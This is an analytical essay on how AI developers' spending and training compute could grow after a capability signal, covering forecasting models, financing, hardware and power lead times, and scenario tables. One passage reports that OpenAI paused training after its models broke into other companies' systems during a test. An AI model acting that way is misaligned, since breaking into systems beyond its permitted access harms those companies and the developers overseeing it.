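Economists and forecasters have built investment into models of AI progress in very different ways.

| Model | Rule for spending | Effect of a capability signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the cost doubles every two years up to 1% of US GDP | None |
| Davidson, 2023 | Spending = world output × AI's share, and the share grows faster after a "wake-up" | Spending speeds up once AI can do enough work |
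| Epoch AI's GATE, 2025 | Choose the investment that maximises Σ u(C_t)/(1 + ρ)^t | The best amount changes at once |

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI. It assumes a spending path, based partly on what governments have spent on projects such as the Apollo programme, that gives about $1.4 billion for the largest training run in 2026. If final runs take 12% of a $20 billion training budget, the share they took at MiniMax, a leading developer now spends about $2.4 billion a year on all its final runs, so Cotra's figure for the largest one looks reasonable. But the paper's growth rate looks too low. A tenfold rise would take almost seven years at that rate, compared with about two at the pace of OpenAI's recent compute spending.

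*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models spending on AI as depending partly on its capability. The share of world output spent on AI grows at a moderate rate until AI can readily automate a few per cent of the world's mental work. Companies and governments are then assumed to recognise AI's potential and increase that share faster, up to a ceiling. This is closer to what happened at Anthropic, where investment followed evidence of useful work. But the hyperscalers' spending has climbed steadily since 2023, with no single moment of recognition, and Davidson's model leaves out the possibility that bond investors refuse to lend.

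Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) derives spending instead of assuming it. An imaginary planner runs the whole economy and chooses each year how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. The planner aims to maximize people's satisfaction from consumption, with later years counting for less. More computing lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. The model makes it costly to expand too quickly, but the planner still invests trillions of dollars a year from the start, many times what companies actually spend.

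Suppose an investment has a 10% chance of raising world output, about $120 trillion a year, by half for one year. A planner who counts everyone's gains would pay up to $6 trillion for it, the full expected gain. A private investor counts only its own profit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. At that share, the investor's expected profit is about $120 billion.

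The planner in GATE's basic version also knows exactly how much automation each dollar will buy. Epoch AI offers two optional changes that each reduce investment. One makes the planner uncertain, and the other makes it ignore some of the benefits of research to others. Investors may also be right to spend less if extra computing can do less than GATE assumes. The gap is therefore poor evidence that investors are making a mistake, but it suggests that a government might pay for a jump that no investor would, because a government can count gains to the whole country.

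### Why the money might not come

Investors may accept a result and still doubt its commercial value. If a model finds a mathematical proof, a computer can check every line, but a correct proof doesn't show whether a law firm will pay for the model.

Investors may also expect competition to remove the profit. A result that rivals can copy within months is worth much less to shareholders than to the public. If a better model triples a developer's sales from $50 billion to $150 billion but rivals force its profit margin down from 40% to 10%, its profit falls from $20 billion to $15 billion. Björkegren cites research finding that downloadable models sell for 70–90% less than equally capable closed ones.

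A developer that publishes its strongest evidence of greater capability helps its rivals and perhaps criminals. If it keeps the evidence secret, outside investors have to guess at its value, and they may offer less than the evidence justifies or pay too much because of a rumour.

Developers can also choose to slow down. OpenAI paused its training after its models broke into other companies' systems during a test in July 2026, and Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better security and alignment first.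 Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work.

The delay has little effect on Anthropic's spending. Six weeks of its training budget is $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion, and it still has to pay for most of the computers, which it can use for smaller experiments or for customers. The delay doesn't seem to have scared investors away either. Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month, possibly the same one, in its October prospectus and warned that safety measures might slow its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Investors still bought the shares. They may doubt that such restraint will last. Amodei claims that Anthropic has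 often given up revenue for its mission, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't.

Governments could impose further delays. In early November, potential investors doubted that Anthropic could list that month, according to Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026), but the listing went ahead. Amodei wants a law that makes developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to build the next one. A 90-day delay to all of a project's income would cut the project's value by about 3% for an investor who requires a 15% annual return.

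*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei has also asked lawmakers to block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety improves as well. Such a rule could reduce the supply of capital far more, because it could remove the very large payoffs shareholders hope for. If it cut the best outcome of the $10 billion project described earlier from $200 billion to $50 billion, shareholders' expected payoff would be $8.6 billion, and they would refuse to invest. Lenders' expected payoff would still be $4.7 billion, and they would not replace the shareholders.

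## How far a budget could rise in three, twelve and twenty-four months

Once investors agree to supply more money, a developer can get more training compute in three ways. It can move computers it already has from serving customers to training, which takes days or weeks and requires no new capital. It can outbid other users for computers that are already running, which takes one to three months. Or it can pay for new capacity, which requires a great deal of capital and usually takes one to three years.

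### Taking computers from customers

Most of the chips that serve customers can also train models, but moving them to training means losing sales. Rijo reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Each dollar of computing moved to training could therefore have cost it almost $7 of revenue. Serving took 20% to 28% of its compute bill, so moving half of that computing to training would have raised training compute by only 13% to 19%, while putting up to half of its revenue at risk.

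A developer can reduce the damage by leaving the computers that serve customers in place and using every new one for training, but customers would soon notice. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's AI chips can process is growing only 3.4-fold. Both estimates are rough, but there were signs of a shortage in spring 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged.

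Google has more chips it could reassign. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google had working chips equivalent to about 4 million Nvidia H100s. *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* puts Google DeepMind's share at 1 million to 2.5 million. However, about half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, where customers such as Anthropic have contracts for it.

### Outbidding other users

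Anthropic took over much of SpaceX's computing capacity within about two months. Under agreements of May 2026, it received the capacity in stages during May and June at a reduced fee, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). Forlini reports that by October Anthropic had agreed to deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill more than tripled between the first and third quarters.

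The five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so there is more to bid for. But Epoch AI notes that much of the rest is under long contracts, so a bidder may have to pay the current users to give it up. By May 2026 an hour on an AI chip cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, puts the premium for short-term rental at over 50%.

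### Lead times for new capacity

New capacity needs chips, memory, a building and electricity at the same time, so the slowest of them sets the date. Epoch AI estimated most of these lead times in September 2025:

| What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips for an existing building | About 6 months |
| A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years |
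| A site that uses a gigawatt or more | 1–3 years |
| A very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Much more output from an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Some projects fall well outside these ranges. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will take four to five years. Installing the chips is a small part of the wait. In May 2025, CoreWeave needed about three months to get from chip delivery to first revenue, and by the end of that year it needed only weeks.

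Chip deliveries can jump if manufacturers have prepared long in advance. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. A surprise order could not raise deliveries as quickly, because the main machines for expanding a chip factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

Memory may be even tighter. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory that AI chips use, had sold all of its 2026 output by October 2025. Micron began building a memory factory in Idaho in 2023 and did not expect it to start production until mid-2027.

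Patel expects the United States to add 20 gigawatts of power a year without much trouble, using gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. But at the end of 2025 GE Vernova, a large maker of gas turbines, had orders and reservations stretching into 2029. Dominion Energy, which supplies northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that the largest new data centres might wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

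An AI developer can shorten the wait by renting from companies that already have sites, permits and power. Epoch AI describes five parallel projects that borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres for Anthropic. That is about $10.6 billion per gigawatt for the buildings alone.

No budget increase would quickly produce a much larger single site. In a collection of short updates titled *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI expects no data centre to have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Before then, a developer with a much bigger budget would have to spend it on more experiments or spread one training run over several sites.

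### Epoch AI's argument that lead times slow growth

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that growth in developers' compute would soon slow. In its view, nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors pay for a smaller increase, see what it earns and then decide on the next. Each increase also takes longer than the last, because a developer that once rented spare chips now needs new buildings and eventually new chip factories. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold rise in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year to the lead time.

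OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion, a 67-fold rise, around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. One extra year per tenfold rise would account for less than two years of that delay. The projected delay is longer because investors pause after each increase and the extra waits add up.

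The argument applies to a developer's total compute. Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, as developers gave training a larger share of that total. It also said the slowdown might be milder if investors learned to predict returns without waiting for a finished product, companies applied for permits before they had funding, or a government paid to speed up construction.

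The slowdown had not reached the leading developers by late 2026. OpenAI expected to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. Lenders also did not wait for returns. They financed the five Anthropic sites before construction began, and provided much of the money before Anthropic's revenue surged. But the leading developers also grew by taking a larger share of the world's compute, which cannot continue for long. The expected pause in record-sized sites until late 2027 fits the argument about construction, and OpenAI's plans imply slower growth. It forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growth of 2.5 times a year, down from about three. Epoch AI probably identified the causes of delay correctly but expected them to matter too soon.

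### A formula for growth in training compute

A developer's training compute depends on how much it spends on computing, what share of that goes to training and what the computing costs:

growth in training compute = (new training share / old share) × (new compute spending / old spending) / (new price of compute / old price)

Suppose a developer raises the share of its compute spending that goes to training from 20% to 50%. Its training compute rises to 2.5 times its original level with no new capital. If it also doubles its total compute spending, its training compute rises to 5 times the original level, or 4 times if the rush to buy compute raises prices by 25%. With that price increase, the training budget is still five times as large, but a fifth of it pays for higher prices.

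The price in the formula is an average over everything the developer rents. If the developer doubles its spending and pays 50% more for each new computer, while existing contracts stay at the old price, the average rises by only 20%.

A starting share of 20% is low for today's leading developers. OpenAI's was probably 40% to 56%, and Anthropic's may have been 72% to 80% in the first half of 2026. At those shares, even if Anthropic stopped serving customers, its training compute would rise to only 1.25 to 1.4 times its current level. Most of any larger rise would have to come from new spending.

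### A strong signal on day 0

A hypothetical developer spends $40 billion a year on computing, half of it on training, when a strong capability signal arrives. Its existing contracts will raise the yearly bill to $55 billion after three months, $100 billion after twelve and $120 billion after 24, roughly in line with Anthropic's payment schedule. Even without the signal, its training budget would therefore triple in two years if its suppliers delivered on time.

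The signal leads it to buy more on top. Every figure in this table is an assumption:

| | Cautious | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted growth that arrives on time | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Training share after the signal | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Extra yearly spending at month 3 | $0 | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Extra yearly spending at month 12 | $0 | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Extra yearly spending at month 24 | $10 billion | $50 billion | $120 billion |
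| Rise in the average price of compute | 0% | 10% | 25% |

The fast case's $20 billion at month 3 assumes a repeat of Anthropic's purchase of $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. The estimates assume that the extra computers at month 3 are already running and that all later additions are new. By the earlier rent formula, every $10 billion of yearly rent for new computers requires $27 billion of assets. Lenders supply 80% of that, and states and suppliers supply the rest as equity in the projects. In the middle and fast cases, new shareholders of the developer cover its extra rent.

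The next table shows only the additional money, added up from day 0. "Paid out" means the extra rent to date plus the cost of new assets in use, so it leaves out spending on unfinished buildings.

| Month | Case | Shareholders | Lenders | States and suppliers | Total raised | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cautious | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | Middle | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1 billion |
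| 3 | Fast | $30 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion | $80 billion | $3 billion |
| 12 | Cautious | $0 | $22 billion | $5 billion | $27 billion | $0 |
| 12 | Middle | $50 billion | $86 billion | $22 billion | $158 billion | $40 billion |
| 12 | Fast | $120 billion | $216 billion | $54 billion | $390 billion | $110 billion |
| 24 | Cautious | $0 | $22 billion | $5 billion | $27 billion | $32 billion |
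| 24 | Middle | $50 billion | $86 billion | $22 billion | $158 billion | $156 billion |
| 24 | Fast | $120 billion | $216 billion | $54 billion | $390 billion | $384 billion |

When the developer pays more than it raises, it covers the difference with cash it already has. The fast case has a demanding schedule, but Anthropic raised similar sums from shareholders just as quickly in 2026. Lenders could supply $40 billion within three months if a hyperscaler sold bonds and acted as landlord. They probably couldn't do so that quickly through a new special-purpose vehicle.

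The compute that results is:

| Month | Case | Yearly compute bill | Yearly training budget | Training compute (day 0 = 1) | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cautious | $51 billion | $26 billion | 1.3 | Investors' doubts |
| 3 | Middle | $65 billion | $39 billion | 1.8 | Running computers for rent |
| 3 | Fast | $75 billion | $53 billion | 2.1 | Running computers for rent |
| 12 | Cautious | $85 billion | $43 billion | 2.1 | Late buildings and power |
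| 12 | Middle | $120 billion | $72 billion | 3.3 | Finished buildings with power |
| 12 | Fast | $150 billion | $105 billion | 4.2 | Chips and memory |
| 24 | Cautious | $110 billion | $55 billion | 2.8 | Investors' doubts |
| 24 | Middle | $170 billion | $102 billion | 4.6 | Power and construction |
| 24 | Fast | $240 billion | $168 billion | 6.7 | Chip and memory factories |

After two years the training budget is 2.8 times its starting size in the cautious case, 5.1 times in the middle case and 8.4 times in the fast case. The cautious result is slightly below what existing contracts would provide if delivered on time, because the developer loses more compute to late buildings than it gains from the signal.

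In the fast case, customers have about 10% less computing power at month 3 than on day 0. By month 12 they have 80% more, but demand may have grown much faster.

These figures ignore improvements in AI chips, which have historically given about 30% more computing per dollar each year. A machine bought at month 24 might therefore do 1.7 times as much work per dollar as one bought at the start, which would raise the later results, particularly in the fast case.

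Money is not the main limit in the middle or fast case, but it nearly is in the fast one, where the $390 billion raised is almost all of the roughly $415 billion that investors might add in a year at today's prices. In an article about a panel of executives from three neoclouds, The Information calls capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck. That is plausible for neoclouds but less so for a developer with Anthropic's cash. The article also cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the fast case's $270 billion of new assets would provide 5.4 gigawatts, compared with 7.1 at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion.

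### One developer alone, or all of them at once

A developer that surges alone can take computers and delivery slots from others. If several surge after the same signal, they bid against one another for machines that nobody can make much faster. At worst, their extra spending only raises prices, and each developer gets only the compute it had already contracted. Each can still raise the share of that compute used for training to 70%, as in the fast case.

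| Training compute in the fast case (day 0 = 1) | Month 3 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer surges alone | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| All surge, and no extra compute is available | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The difference is small at month 3, when most growth comes from existing contracts and the higher training share, but large by month 24. By then the worst case is probably too pessimistic, because chip makers that began expanding on day 0 could be producing more. Some of that output already has buyers, though. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, and 22V Research (2026) infers from Broadcom's September conference call that Anthropic alone will need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028.

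Three developers in the fast case would together need about $1.17 trillion within a year, almost all of the $1.2 trillion that investors might add in exchange for clearly higher returns. Each developer would then pay more for capital as well as for computers.

### The assumptions that matter most

The next table varies one assumption at a time from its cautious value to its fast one, keeping the others at their middle-case values. The ranges show the resulting training compute.

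| Assumption changed | Month 3 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute spending | 1.5 to 2.0 | 3.5 to 6.5 |
| Training share | 1.5 to 2.1 | 3.9 to 5.4 |
| Rise in the price of compute | 1.6 to 2.0 | 4.1 to 5.1 |
| Contracted growth that arrives on time | 1.7 to 1.8 | 4.1 to 4.6 |

The two most important assumptions are how much extra compute the developer can buy and what share of its total compute it uses for training. They matter about equally at month 3, but by month 24 the extra compute matters about twice as much as the training share. The training share is harder for outsiders to check, because developers rarely publish it. If a developer already used three quarters of its compute for training, as Anthropic may, and kept that share, its training compute would reach only 1.5 times its starting level at month 3 and 3.9 times at month 24.
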